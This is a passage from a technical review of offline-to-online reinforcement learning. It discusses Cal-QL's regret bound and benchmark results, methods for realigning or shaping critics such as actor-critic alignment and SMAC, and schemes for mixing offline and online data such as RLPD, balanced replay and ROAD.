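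The proof splits the regret as Cal-QL's analysis does. The estimate at the start can be too low only because of Bellman errors along the comparison policy's path, which the offline data limit if they cover that path. It can be too high only because of errors along the agent's own path, which the online data limit.

Song and colleagues illustrate the need for online data with a three-state task. From $A$ the agent can go to $B$, where every action earns 1, or to $C$, where only one of two actions earns 1. The dataset covers $A$ and $B$, and therefore an optimal policy, but two Q-functions that fit it equally well disagree about which action is right in $C$. An agent trained offline may go to $C$ and choose the wrong action every time. With online interaction, it would receive no reward for that action and correct its Q-function.

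### What calibration adds to the bound

Nakamoto and colleagues state the regret of Cal-QL as the smaller of two expressions:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{\underbrace{C^\mu_{\pi^\star} H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal{F}|}}_{\text{coverage bound}},\ \underbrace{K\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\star(s_0) - V^\mu(s_0)\big] + H\sqrt{d_\mu K \log|\mathcal{F}|}}_{\text{reference bound}}\Big\}\Big)$$

The coverage bound has the same form as the Hybrid RL result. Its coefficient $C^\mu_{\pi^\star}$ takes the maximum only over Q-functions that satisfy the floor, so it can't exceed the original coefficient. The reference bound has no transfer coefficient. It limits regret to the gap between the best policy and the reference policy in each round, plus a learning term that depends on $d_\mu$, the rank of the reference policy's function class. The theorem assumes that $d_\mu$ is no larger than $d$.

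As a made-up example, suppose $H\sqrt{d\log|\mathcal{F}|} = 2$, $C^\mu_{\pi^\star} = 5$, $d_\mu = d$ and the gap between the policies is 0.05. After 10,000 rounds, the coverage bound is $5 \times 2 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ and the reference bound is $500 + 200 = 700$. After a million rounds, they are 10,000 and 52,000. The two bounds are equal at 25,600 rounds. A good reference policy therefore improves the guarantee early in fine-tuning. Later the coverage bound is tighter, and with a poor reference policy it is tighter almost from the start.

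The theorem covers an idealised algorithm:

- It has no CQL penalty. It assumes instead that every candidate Q-function already lies at or below the comparison policy's true values, then raises each fitted function to the reference values. Nakamoto and colleagues leave the exact link between this assumption and the penalty to future work.
- It knows the reference values exactly and solves each regression exactly, over a class that contains every Bellman target it needs.
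- It starts from a Q-function of zero, not from a pretrained network, and keeps the offline data in every regression. The bound doesn't apply to fine-tuning without retention.

The last step of the printed proof also needs a further argument. The proof derives the coverage bound when the critic is above the floor in most rounds and the reference bound otherwise, then concludes that the smaller of the two bounds always holds. These two cases alone establish only the larger bound. The theorem gives a plausible reason why a good reference policy should help, but the evidence that Cal-QL works comes from experiments.

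### Results on eleven tasks

Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with CQL, IQL and other methods on 11 tasks. They used six seeds and included offline data in the fine-tuning batches. Fine-tuning ranged from 100,000 steps for the camera-based pick-and-place task to 1.25 million for Kitchen. The table gives the average score out of 100 before and after fine-tuning, with regret in brackets. Regret is averaged over the fine-tuning steps, and 1 is the worst value.

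| Tasks | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntMaze (4) | 47 → 90 (0.21) | 56 → 74 (0.29) | 47 → 95 (0.15) |
| Kitchen (3) | 47 → 53 (0.52) | 48 → 53 (0.54) | 42 → 76 (0.33) |
| Adroit (3) | 28 → 57 (0.64) | 45 → 75 (0.37) | 39 → 96 (0.26) |
| Pick-and-place (1) | 50 → 97 (0.15) | 49 → 81 (0.32) | 49 → 99 (0.11) |
| All (11) | 42 → 71 (0.41) | 50 → 69 (0.38) | 44 → 90 (0.22) |

Cal-QL started at about the same level as CQL and below IQL, so its advantage came from fine-tuning. On the pen-twirling task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Without this task, the gap between their average final scores shrinks from 19 points to 12.

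Close-up learning curves for Kitchen, Adroit and pick-and-place show that CQL's performance dipped at the start of fine-tuning. Cal-QL had a smaller dip and recovered quickly, but it did not eliminate the dip in every case.

Hy-Q averaged only 24 on these tasks, despite its guarantee. A stronger competitor is RLPD, an online method that trains from scratch and draws half of each batch from the offline dataset. Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with RLPD at an update-to-data ratio of 20, after giving Cal-QL the layer normalisation and critic ensemble that RLPD uses. Over three seeds, Cal-QL generally matched or beat RLPD's final scores, with lower regret. But Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD overtook a pretrained Cal-QL agent in three environments, even though the agent kept its offline data. Which method does better probably depends on the implementation, and Cal-QL's advantage over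 training from scratch is less certain than its advantage over CQL.

### When the floor is active

Nakamoto and colleagues also measured the bounding rate in their comparison of narrow and diverse AntMaze datasets. This rate is the fraction of transitions for which the reference value exceeds the critic's value, so that the floor applies. On the diverse data it stayed close to zero, so Cal-QL was effectively the same as CQL, which explains why the two methods performed alike. On the narrow data, where only CQL's performance dropped, the floor was active for many more transitions.

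The quality of the recorded behaviour helps explain the difference. The scripted controller's high returns set a high floor. Most trips in the diverse dataset miss the goal and earn nothing, so they set a floor of 0, which constrains the critic only if its values turn negative. Nakamoto and colleagues add that CQL is less likely to underestimate values when the dataset is diverse. One can compute the bounding rate during pretraining, and a rate near zero means calibration will change little.

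The choice of reward can also make the floor ineffective. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* ran Cal-QL on Kitchen with a binary reward and datasets collected by its own online agents. On the "complete" and "mixed" versions, fine-tuning failed to improve the offline policy and even made it worse, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had reported large gains with the D4RL data. With an accumulated reward on "complete", the policy lost less or improved. The study attributes this to a richer learning signal. The floor may also have contributed, because a recording that never earns the binary reward has a return of 0, which puts the floor at 0.

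### Cal-QL against newer methods

Cal-QL remains strong on the mazes for which it was developed, but does badly on newer ones. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduces FQL, which uses a generative flow model as its policy, and compares it with Cal-QL on the D4RL mazes. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison on OGBench. The averages below cover five D4RL mazes and six tasks in OGBench's large and giant mazes:

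| Method | D4RL AntMaze | OGBench AntMaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cal-QL | 55.0 → 98.4 | 3.3 → 5.0 |
| ReBRAC | 82.6 → 80.4 | 54.5 → 96.5 |
| FQL | 74.8 → 95.4 | 42.0 → 76.5 |
| RLPD (no pretraining) | 0 → 96.0 | 0 → 64.0 |

On five of the six OGBench tasks, Cal-QL scored 0 both before and after fine-tuning. Its offline training had already failed, so we can't tell from these runs whether its values were stable at the switch to online training. Calibration did not make up for the poor offline policy. ReBRAC, which puts no floor under its values, did best on these mazes.

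Cal-QL's critic can also fail when another algorithm takes over. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) pretrained agents with several methods and fine-tuned them with SAC for 200,000 steps, using a rollout warm-up and 50% offline data. For one set of agents, they used Cal-QL on the four tasks with observed returns and CQL on the other two. Performance dropped sharply on three of the four Cal-QL tasks. With regret scaled from 0 (the lowest in each environment) to 1 (the highest), this set averaged 0.448, the IQL agents 0.471, and the agents pretrained with SMAC, the paper's own method, 0.031.

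SMAC trains the critic so that its values rise in the direction in which good dataset actions become more likely. This shapes the differences in value between neighbouring actions as well as the values' overall height. The comparison is a harder test for Cal-QL than the original one, because SAC drops the penalty at the switch, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues kept it. But a calibrated scale evidently doesn't make a critic safe to use with every online algorithm. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) also describes Cal-QL as still prone to unlearning when online training begins.

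Other parts of the procedure can make calibration nearly unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues tested their method, WSRL, on three Kitchen tasks, starting it from a critic trained with CQL, IQL or Cal-QL. The three critics worked about equally well, with a small advantage for Cal-QL on one task. But Cal-QL itself still suffered the downward spiral when fine-tuned without offline data.

### How much an almost correct critic can save

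*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* had the agent maximise value during pretraining to try to bring the critic closer to the values that fine-tuning has to learn. This did not improve online performance, and the critic's preferences between actions hardly changed.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove that a critic can be close to the best policy's Q-function everywhere and still save no online data in the worst case. They construct a family of tasks and a single pretrained critic whose error is at most $\zeta H$ at every state and action in all of them, where $\zeta$ can be small. Any algorithm that starts from this critic needs at least on the order of

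$$\frac{H^3 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes to bring its average regret down to $\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe the task. Existing algorithms achieve the same rate from scratch. The critic fits every task in the family equally well, so it carries no information about which one the agent faces. The result applies when the required accuracy $\epsilon$ is finer than a constant multiple of the critic's error. A coarser goal may still be cheaper to reach with the critic than without it.

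How the errors are distributed can matter more than their average size. Li and Zhang reduce online exploration when the critic is either exactly right at a state-action pair or wrong by at least $\beta$, and no policy visits the wrong pairs with probability above $\rho$ at any step. Their algorithm, O2O-LSVI, computes upper and lower confidence limits for each value from online data. Once both limits lie within $\beta/2$ of the pretrained value, the pair can't be wrong by $\beta$ or more, so the algorithm uses the pretrained value and stops exploring there. It explores the other pairs as usual.

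The guaranteed number of episodes is about $\min\{\epsilon/\beta + \rho,\ 1\}$ times that of a standard online algorithm, or a fifth as many when $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$. A neural critic is seldom exactly right anywhere, but a version of the theorem allows small errors, which add to the regret. The algorithm still requires the value of $\beta$ in advance. In a small simulated task that met the conditions, it reduced total regret by 15.6%, and a neural version matched or beat the other methods tested on AntMaze.

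## Is the right scale enough?

Cal-QL corrects the scale of a critic's values, but the critic can still rank actions wrongly and make the policy worse as soon as training resumes.

*Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Zhang, 2023) isolated this problem. Yu and Zhang trained agents offline on hopper-medium, then updated only the actor, using states from hopper-random. The agents collected no new data and their critics stayed fixed, so the values could not drift. Performance still fell, whether the agent came from CQL, AWAC or a version of SAC with an added imitation term. States from a random policy make this a harsh test, since a competent Hopper agent would rarely visit many of them. But the result means the way a critic already ranks actions can be enough to damage a good policy.

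### Rebuilding the critic around the policy

Yu and Zhang assume that the offline policy deserves more trust than its critic. For a fixed critic, the policy that minimises SAC's actor loss is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Read backwards, this gives the critic that would justify a given policy:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + Z(s)$$

$Z(s)$ is the same for every action in a state. Actor-critic alignment discards the offline critic, sets $\alpha$ to 1, uses the offline policy as $\pi$ and fits only $Z$ to Bellman targets from the dataset. The policy then determines how Q-values differ between actions, and the rewards determine their overall level. When online training starts, the actor is already at the minimum of its loss, so it doesn't change until the critic learns something new. To let the critic learn, the method replaces $Z(s)$ online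 with a network $R(s,a)$ that is initially equal to it.

In the hopper-random test, alignment preserved the performance of the SAC agent and slowed the decline of the CQL agent. With ordinary fine-tuning on 15 locomotion datasets, aligned agents gained 18.6 points on average in 100,000 steps, while the same offline agents lost 4.7 points without alignment. On nine of the datasets, Yu and Zhang also fine-tuned without the offline data, and the average gain was 9.0 points, compared with 9.3 when they kept the data. When they started $R$ from the offline critic instead of $Z$, the drop on hopper-medium came back.

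In exchange for this stability, the method discards what the offline critic learned about rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, an action with one-tenth the probability density of another gets a value 2.3 lower, even in a task where the best possible return is 1. Online training then has to correct such gaps in the new critic wherever the policy was wrong.

Optimistic critic reconstruction, the method of Luo and colleagues, keeps more of the reward information. It prepares a new critic in two steps, both on the offline dataset:

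1. Re-evaluation holds the offline policy fixed and trains a critic for it with the ordinary SAC or TD3 target, without a conservative penalty. This removes the evaluation mismatch.
2. Alignment lowers the values of actions that the new critic rates too highly compared with the policy's own choice.

For SAC, the second step uses the policy's most likely action $\dot a$ as an anchor and trains the critic towards

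$$Q'(s,a) = \min\Big(Q(s,\dot a) - \alpha\big[\log \pi_{\text{off}}(\dot a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{off}}(a \mid s)\big],\ Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Suppose the anchor's value is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the log-probability of another action is 2 lower. That action's value can be at most $10 - 0.2 \times 2 = 9.6$. Alignment would lower a re-evaluated value of 12 to 9.6 but leave a value of 7 unchanged. A second loss term holds the anchor's value in place so that the critic's values don't all fall. TD3's policy is deterministic and has no log-probabilities, so its cap depends on an action's distance from the policy's action.

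Re-evaluation alone is not enough because it does not protect against overestimated actions. Luo and colleagues bound its error under the assumption that the dataset covers the policy's behaviour, but the bound is an average over the actions the policy takes. It does not limit errors on other actions, which can also affect an actor that is updated towards high values. When they updated offline policies with a re-evaluated critic, performance fell sharply and did not recover, even if the critic kept adapting to the changing policy. Performance remained stable with the aligned critic.

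Alignment alone would leave a pessimistic critic's values at the wrong level, because it doesn't change the anchor's value and can only lower the others. Which steps are needed depends on the offline method. TD3+BC needs only alignment, while IQL needs both. For CQL, Luo and colleagues found that constraining the policy during fine-tuning could be enough alone, although performance improved faster with the full procedure.

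Their complete method always includes that constraint, which holds the policy near the best one found so far, so its benchmark results do not measure reconstruction alone. Over 12 locomotion datasets, the SAC version averaged 102.5 after 100,000 online steps, against 92.7 for Yu and Zhang's method and 91.6 for Cal-QL. It did less well on the four medium and large AntMaze tasks, rising from 43 to 58 in 200,000 steps. The preparation can also lower performance before the agent goes online. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the TD3 version's policy fell from 92.0 to 78.6 during reconstruction, though most policies changed little or improved. On hopper-medium, the two steps took about three hours, on top of 5.4 hours of CQL training.

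### SMAC shapes the critic during offline training

SMAC, or score-matched actor-critic, uses the same relation between policy and critic, but de Lara and Shkurti build it into offline training. In statistics, the score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-probability, here with respect to the action. It points towards more likely actions. Taking this gradient on both sides of the relation removes $Z(s)$, so at an optimum of SAC's objective

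$$\nabla_a \log \pi^\star(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla_a Q^\star(s,a)$$

For example, suppose an optimal policy draws a one-dimensional action from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. At an action of 0.7 the score is $-(0.7 - 0.5)/0.2^2 = -5$, so the critic's slope there must be $-0.5$. At 0.9 the slope is $-1$. The value is highest at 0.5 and is lower by 0.05 at 0.7 and by 0.2 at 0.9. The identity determines this shape but not the value at the peak, which could be 1 or 100.

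The optimal policy is unknown offline, so SMAC substitutes the score of good actions in the dataset. With $\hat g(s,a)$ as the estimated score, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{SM}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a}\Big[\big\|\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a) - \alpha_\psi(s)\,\hat g(s,a)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Half of the actions come from the current policy and half are uniformly random. A small network learns the factor $\alpha_\psi(s)$ for each state, so the penalty constrains the direction of the slope more than its size. A flat critic with a factor of zero would also satisfy the penalty, but the rewards in the usual TD loss, to which the penalty is added with a weight of 40 or 50, prevent this.

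CQL also lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, but it does not specify how those values should vary from one action to another. SMAC's penalty makes them rise towards actions that worked in the data, so when the actor chooses an unfamiliar action, the critic's gradient points back towards those better actions.

A diffusion model supplies the score. De Lara and Shkurti add varying amounts of noise to dataset actions and train the model to predict the noise. For a lightly disturbed action, the predicted noise is proportional to the score and shows the direction of likely actions. The model also receives the outcome of the trajectory each action came from, scaled so that the best outcome is 1. SMAC then queries the model with an outcome of 1 to get the score for actions from the most successful trajectories rather than for average behaviour. In three tasks, removing the conditioning on outcomes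 made the offline policies worse and brought back slight performance drops online.

The substitution is the weak point in the derivation because the best trajectories in a dataset may be far from optimal, and people or scripted controllers do not choose actions by SAC's rule. De Lara and Shkurti present the identity only as motivation. They also plotted the policy and critic of an online SAC agent in a simple reaching task and found that the identity roughly held throughout training. But SAC's actor loss already enforces something close to this, and the result doesn't show that the dataset's score resembles the one SAC will eventually reach.

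### How well SMAC transfers

In de Lara and Shkurti's tests with SAC, performance dropped for Cal-QL on three of four tasks, IQL on four of six, and TD3+BC on five of six. This happened even though training began with a warm-up of 5,000 rollout transitions and drew half of each batch from offline data. SMAC transferred to both SAC and TD3 with no drop on any of the six tasks.

The next table compares SMAC, fine-tuned with SAC, against the best result that any earlier offline method achieved with any of four online algorithms. These are SAC, TD3, TD3+BC and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates stored actions and gives more weight to the better ones. Regret is the average gap to the highest reward in each task, in that task's units.

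| Task | SMAC, then SAC | Best earlier combination | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door | 50.3 | 120.0 (IQL, then SAC) | 58% lower |
| Kitchen | 131.4 | 256.6 (Cal-QL, then TD3+BC) | 49% lower |
| Relocate | 62.8 | 95.2 (IQL, then TD3) | 34% lower |
| Pen | 5.3 | 8.0 (Cal-QL, then SAC) | 34% lower |
| Hopper | 386.3 | 293.7 (CQL, then SAC) | 32% higher |
| Walker2d | 650.5 | 454.9 (TD3+BC, then TD3) | 43% higher |

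SMAC's advantage is therefore on the manipulation tasks.

The earlier methods depend heavily on the online algorithm. On Kitchen, Cal-QL's regret was 467.1 with SAC but 256.6 with TD3+BC. In a separate Kitchen test, IQL and Cal-QL agents that kept their own offline objective avoided the sharp collapse they suffered under SAC, though they improved more slowly than SMAC. Their checkpoints were therefore usable but poorly suited to SAC. SMAC's performance deteriorated on Kitchen and Walker2d when it was paired with TD3+BC, probably because the imitation term pulled the policy back towards mediocre actions.

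Neither more data nor more computation closed the gap. On Door, with a dataset of over 10 million samples, all methods started from strong and fairly similar policies, but the performance of the earlier methods could still drop sharply. SMAC's offline phase takes about three times as long as IQL's and twice as long as Cal-QL's, so de Lara and Shkurti gave those two methods proportionally more training on Kitchen. Both still transferred much worse than SMAC.

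The tuning favours SMAC, because De Lara and Shkurti chose the penalty's weight by looking for values that gave strong offline performance and no initial drop online. The smooth transfer on all six tasks therefore partly reflects how they chose the weight. The method doesn't seem very sensitive to this choice, since performance on Kitchen levelled off once the weight was large enough, but someone with a new robot would have to choose the weight before seeing any online results. The comparison also leaves out both alignment methods, so it doesn't show whether shaping the critic offline works better than repairing it afterwards.

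### The reward-valley hypothesis

De Lara and Shkurti explain the drops by the geometry of the policy's weights. In their account, earlier offline methods find good policies that are separated from SAC's eventual solution by a valley of bad ones, and fine-tuning has to cross it. To test this, they mixed the weights before and after fine-tuning,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{offline}} + t\,\theta_{\text{online}}$$

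and ran the resulting policy at various values of $t$ between 0 and 1. They call the two endpoints linearly connected if the reward only changes in one direction along the line.

On Kitchen and Door, the reward fell along the line for all three earlier methods and rose steadily for SMAC. On Hopper, it rose steadily for three of the four methods, the same three that had transferred without a drop. The line plots matched the learning curves in all 12 combinations of method and task, with four seeds each. On Kitchen, the IQL and Cal-QL agents that kept their own objective had no valley either.

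The match is striking, but it doesn't establish the cause. An agent that followed the true gradient of its return in small steps would never move into a valley of lower return. The obvious candidate for what pushes the policy there is a critic whose slopes are wrong, so the valley hypothesis needs the critic's errors and isn't an alternative to them. The collapse could also be the reason a valley appears between the two policies. If a bad critic throws the policy off course, the policy may recover somewhere far away, and a line back to the start would then cross poor policies as a result.

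A dip on the line also doesn't mean that training had to pass through it. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* by Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), even GPT-2 models trained with the same optimiser had a substantial barrier on the straight line between them, but a curved path of low loss connected them. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) notes that in reinforcement learning, too, solutions that look isolated on a line may be connected elsewhere.

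In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested whether the shape of the loss along the line between a network's initial and final weights predicts its final accuracy. They trained image classifiers under many conditions and found no reliable link. Pretraining removed barriers along the line and improved accuracy, but using less data could also remove them and made accuracy worse. De Lara and Shkurti ask about a temporary drop rather than the end result, so this finding is a reason for caution but does not refute them.

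De Lara and Shkurti acknowledge that real training paths are unlikely to be straight. They added a two-dimensional projection of the checkpoints, in which SAC's path crosses a region of low reward. But the learning curves already showed that the intermediate policies were bad, and the projection doesn't show whether a better route existed. The line test also needs the fine-tuned weights, so nobody can use it to predict a drop before going online.

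### What Muon contributes

SMAC differs from the earlier methods in its optimiser, Muon, as well as its penalty. Most deep reinforcement learning uses Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and limits how strongly an update can act in any one direction. De Lara and Shkurti use Muon during offline training and describe it as a stabiliser.

With Adam in place of Muon, SMAC's performance dropped at the switch from offline to online training on three of the six tasks, and its results got worse nearly everywhere except Hopper. SMAC therefore relies on both its penalty and Muon to avoid these drops. Muon alone isn't enough. On Kitchen, it improved the earlier methods' offline performance but made their transfer less stable, and IQL and TD3+BC collapsed completely.

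It is unclear why Muon helps one critic and harms others. De Lara and Shkurti suggest that it finds flatter maxima, which are harder to leave when the online optimum is somewhere else. That would suit SMAC if its solution is already on the same hill as the online optimum, but they did not measure flatness in these agents. Zhang, Kim and colleagues prove that in a small two-layer network, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Muon can reach perfect solutions with an unavoidable barrier between them. The optimiser alone can therefore affect connectivity, and the line plots compare SMAC with Muon against earlier methods without Muon.

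### Checking the critics one by one

A method can get the average Q-value about right and still leave individual critics far off. Many agents carry an ensemble of critics over to online training and compute each target from the minimum of a few randomly drawn members, a technique called REDQ. With ten critics and two drawn per target, each critic is drawn for about a fifth of the targets. If one critic's values are far too low, it will be the minimum every time it is drawn and so determine all of those targets.

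*Transfer-Ready Critics*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes an audit called FOCUS for this situation. Before the first online update, FOCUS scores each critic by its exposure in the targets and by its "conservative Bellman footprint", which measures how much conservative pretraining has affected it. On two AntMaze datasets, medium-diverse and large-diverse, the footprints ranged from nearly equal across the ensemble to having severe outliers. Which critic had the largest footprint also changed during pretraining, so a good offline policy did not guarantee that every critic was safe to transfer.

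In runs with a shortened warm-up, forcing the critics with large footprints into the targets could substantially destabilise training at a checkpoint where the critics differed a lot. Keeping only the half of the ensemble with the smallest footprints had mixed results. Dropping critics removes some of the bad ones, but also the variety that makes the minimum a useful guard against overestimation. All of these audits used a single random seed, and AntMaze results vary widely between seeds, so FOCUS can help spot suspicious critics but is not yet a tested rule for removing them.

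## When does it help to keep training on the offline data?

Keeping the offline data changes what the pretrained critic trains on next, but not the critic it starts from. This prevents the worst collapses, such as those on Kitchen, but every offline transition in a batch replaces an online one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the algorithm mixes the data and on whether the dataset contains better behaviour than the pretrained policy learned from it.

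### What the old data do for the critic

Because state-action pairs share weights in a neural network, the critic has to compromise between the offline and online data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROAD*, describe each critic update as a projection of the Bellman targets onto the functions the network can represent, in which the batch mixture decides which errors count most. As an extreme case, suppose the network has to give an offline pair and an online pair the same value $q$, and their targets are 10 and 4. With an offline share of $m$, the loss is

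$$m\,(q-10)^2 + (1-m)\,(q-4)^2$$

and its minimum is at $q = 4 + 6m$. Without offline data, the new pair has the right value and the old one is wrong by 6. With half-and-half batches, both are wrong by 3. Retention therefore holds old values in place at the expense of a worse fit to new data. Li and colleagues observed this cost in *The Three Regimes*: Cal-QL agents that trained on 50% offline data had a higher TD loss on new transitions than agents that had only a rollout warm-up.

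The old data also supply safer targets than those behind the downward spiral, because the critic keeps training on most of the next states used to compute them, although the next action may still be unfamiliar. In sparse-reward tasks where success ends the episode, the target for the last step of a stored success is just the reward, so an agent that has stopped reaching the goal can still learn correct values near it.

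Yang and colleagues fine-tuned IQL agents on 24 tasks with different fixed shares of offline data. The average scores for Kitchen and for the other tasks look very different:

| Offline share of each batch | Kitchen (3 tasks) | AntMaze and locomotion (21 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.9 | 61.1 |
| 10% | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| 50% | 42.9 | 58.2 |

On Kitchen, drawing 10% of each batch from the offline data was enough to prevent the collapse. On the other tasks, batches with 50% offline data did slightly worse than batches with none. Each task had four seeds, so differences of a few points mean little. On one small maze, the score was 70 with 10% offline data, 8 with 20% and 39 with 30%.

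### Ways to mix the data

The simplest scheme loads the dataset into the replay buffer, adds new transitions as they arrive and samples uniformly. With $N$ offline transitions, the online share of the buffer after $t$ steps is $t/(N+t)$, so the mixture depends on the dataset's size, not its usefulness. After 50,000 steps, online data make up about 5% of the buffer if the dataset has a million transitions, but 93% with the small "complete" Kitchen dataset.

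*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports problems with both large and small datasets. With a large, medium-quality locomotion dataset, keeping offline and online data in one shared buffer gave the agent an early advantage but limited its final performance. With only 22 human demonstrations of the Adroit tasks, batches for the pen task contained too few successes, and the agent explored less well. Always drawing half of each batch from the offline dataset helped in both cases.

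These half-and-half batches are part of RLPD, the method that Ball and colleagues propose. RLPD skips pretraining altogether:

1. Start with a random actor and a large ensemble of random critics, ten by default. Keep the offline dataset and the online transitions in separate buffers.
2. After each environment step, make several gradient updates, each on a batch with equal numbers of offline and online transitions.
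3. For each update, pick one or two target critics at random, use the lower estimate in the Bellman target, and train every critic on that target.
4. Train the actor to maximise the average value over all critics, plus SAC's bonus for randomness.

The critics also use layer normalisation, because their values could diverge without it. Ball and colleagues recommend starting with two target critics, no randomness bonus in the target and networks with three hidden layers, then testing these choices in that order on each new task. On a large AntMaze, for example, taking the minimum of two critics was too pessimistic, and using a single critic chosen at random worked much better.

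On 21 tasks with ten seeds each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method for each group of tasks. It typically caught up with pretrained methods within about 10,000 steps. On the Adroit door task, it reached 2.5 times the best previous score. Changing the share of offline data had a small effect. A share of 25% slightly improved the final score on a Walker2d task, but made learning slower and less consistent when rewards were sparse.

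This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, where 10% offline data worked best on average. The agents' different starting points may explain this. RLPD has no pretrained networks, so the dataset is its only source of prior knowledge, while an IQL agent starts with a policy and critic already trained on it. IQL's actor also imitates the actions in each batch, so a larger share of offline data keeps it closer to the behaviour in the dataset.

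RLPD has become a common starting point for work on real robots. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training them, uses it as its core algorithm.

### Balanced replay

A fixed share still treats all offline transitions alike. Lee and colleagues proposed balanced replay to favour those that resemble the agent's own experience. It ranks each state-action pair by the density ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

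where $d^{\text{on}}$ and $d^{\text{off}}$ are the distributions of the online and offline data. Sampling offline transitions in proportion to $w$ turns $d^{\text{off}}$ into $d^{\text{off}} \times w = d^{\text{on}}$, so the selected transitions are distributed like online ones. This works only where the dataset has coverage, because no weight can bring back a transition that nobody recorded.

Neither density is easy to compute, but their ratio can be learned from samples. Lee and colleagues train a small network by maximising a bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Up to a constant, the objective is

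$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{on}}\Big[\log \frac{w(s,a)}{1+w(s,a)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\Big[\log \frac{1}{1+w(s,a)}\Big]$$

This is the objective of a classifier trained on equal numbers of online and offline pairs to estimate the probability $w/(1+w)$ that a pair is online. A probability of 80% corresponds to a ratio $w$ of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and 20% corresponds to 0.25.

Sampling by the raw ratio could concentrate training on a few transitions. Balanced replay therefore uses $w^{1/T}$, divided by its average over the offline data, with $T = 5$ on the locomotion tasks. The exponent reduces the sixteenfold difference between ratios of 4 and 0.25 to a factor of 1.7. New transitions start with a high priority, set so that the first 1,000 make up about 50% or 75% of the samples. Once the algorithm has used a transition, the transition's estimated ratio replaces its starting priority.

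On Walker2d, transitions from the random dataset soon dropped out of the batches, while those from the medium-expert dataset stayed throughout. Balanced replay also improved faster and more steadily than uniform sampling or online data alone, even when all three used an ensemble of pessimistic critics. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses balanced replay by default.

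Yang and colleagues object that choosing offline data similar to the online data wastes much of the dataset. The agent gets more examples of what it already does and fewer from the rest of the environment.

Song, Lee and Park (2025), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep the principle but drop the extra network. They weight each transition by how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in its trajectory $\tau$:

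$$\omega(\tau) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda\,|\tau|}\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how selective the sampling is, and the method also clips extreme probabilities. Averaging over a trajectory prevents a few transitions from dominating. The weight ignores how often the policy visits the states, which is hard to estimate. The table gives average scores across Cal-QL and two methods based on IQL, after a million online steps with four seeds:

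| Offline data | Shared buffer | Half and half | Balanced replay | Policy likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion, random | 18.8 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 75.4 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 86.6 |
| Locomotion, medium | 70.3 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 97.5 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| AntMaze | 78.6 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 88.2 |

Batches split evenly between offline and online data did about as well as balanced replay, which makes the density network hard to justify here. The likelihood weights helped most with the random data, where they quickly moved training to online data. With medium-expert data, the choice of scheme hardly mattered.

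ROAD, Yang and colleagues' method, adjusts the offline share during training. It treats shares from 10% to 50% as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly picks the one with the best results. Its score for a share is

$$R = \Delta_{\text{off}} - \kappa\,\Delta_{\text{on}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the critic's average value for the policy's actions minus its average value for the stored actions, measured in offline or online states. A high $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ suggests that the policy has improved on the dataset, and a high $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ suggests that the policy is exploiting overestimates. ROAD averaged 72.0 over the 24 tasks, compared with 62.2 for the best single fixed share and 58.5 for choosing among the same shares at random. However, ROAD uses the critic to judge the critic's own training. Yang and colleagues assume that the critic's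 values are trustworthy on the offline data and warn that this assumption may fail when the dataset is narrow.

### The long-run cost

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* argues that continuing to train on offline data hinders fine-tuning once the critic has adjusted. Zhou and colleagues base this on a comparison in three environments, where RLPD, starting from scratch, overtook pretrained Cal-QL agents that kept training on the offline data.

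This shows that the pretrained agents made poor use of their pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the harm from the offline data, because RLPD trained on those data too. Cal-QL also kept its conservative penalty, and Lee and colleagues had already found that such a penalty alone can stop progress. On HalfCheetah, agents with balanced replay failed to improve online if they kept CQL's penalty, but improved quickly without it.

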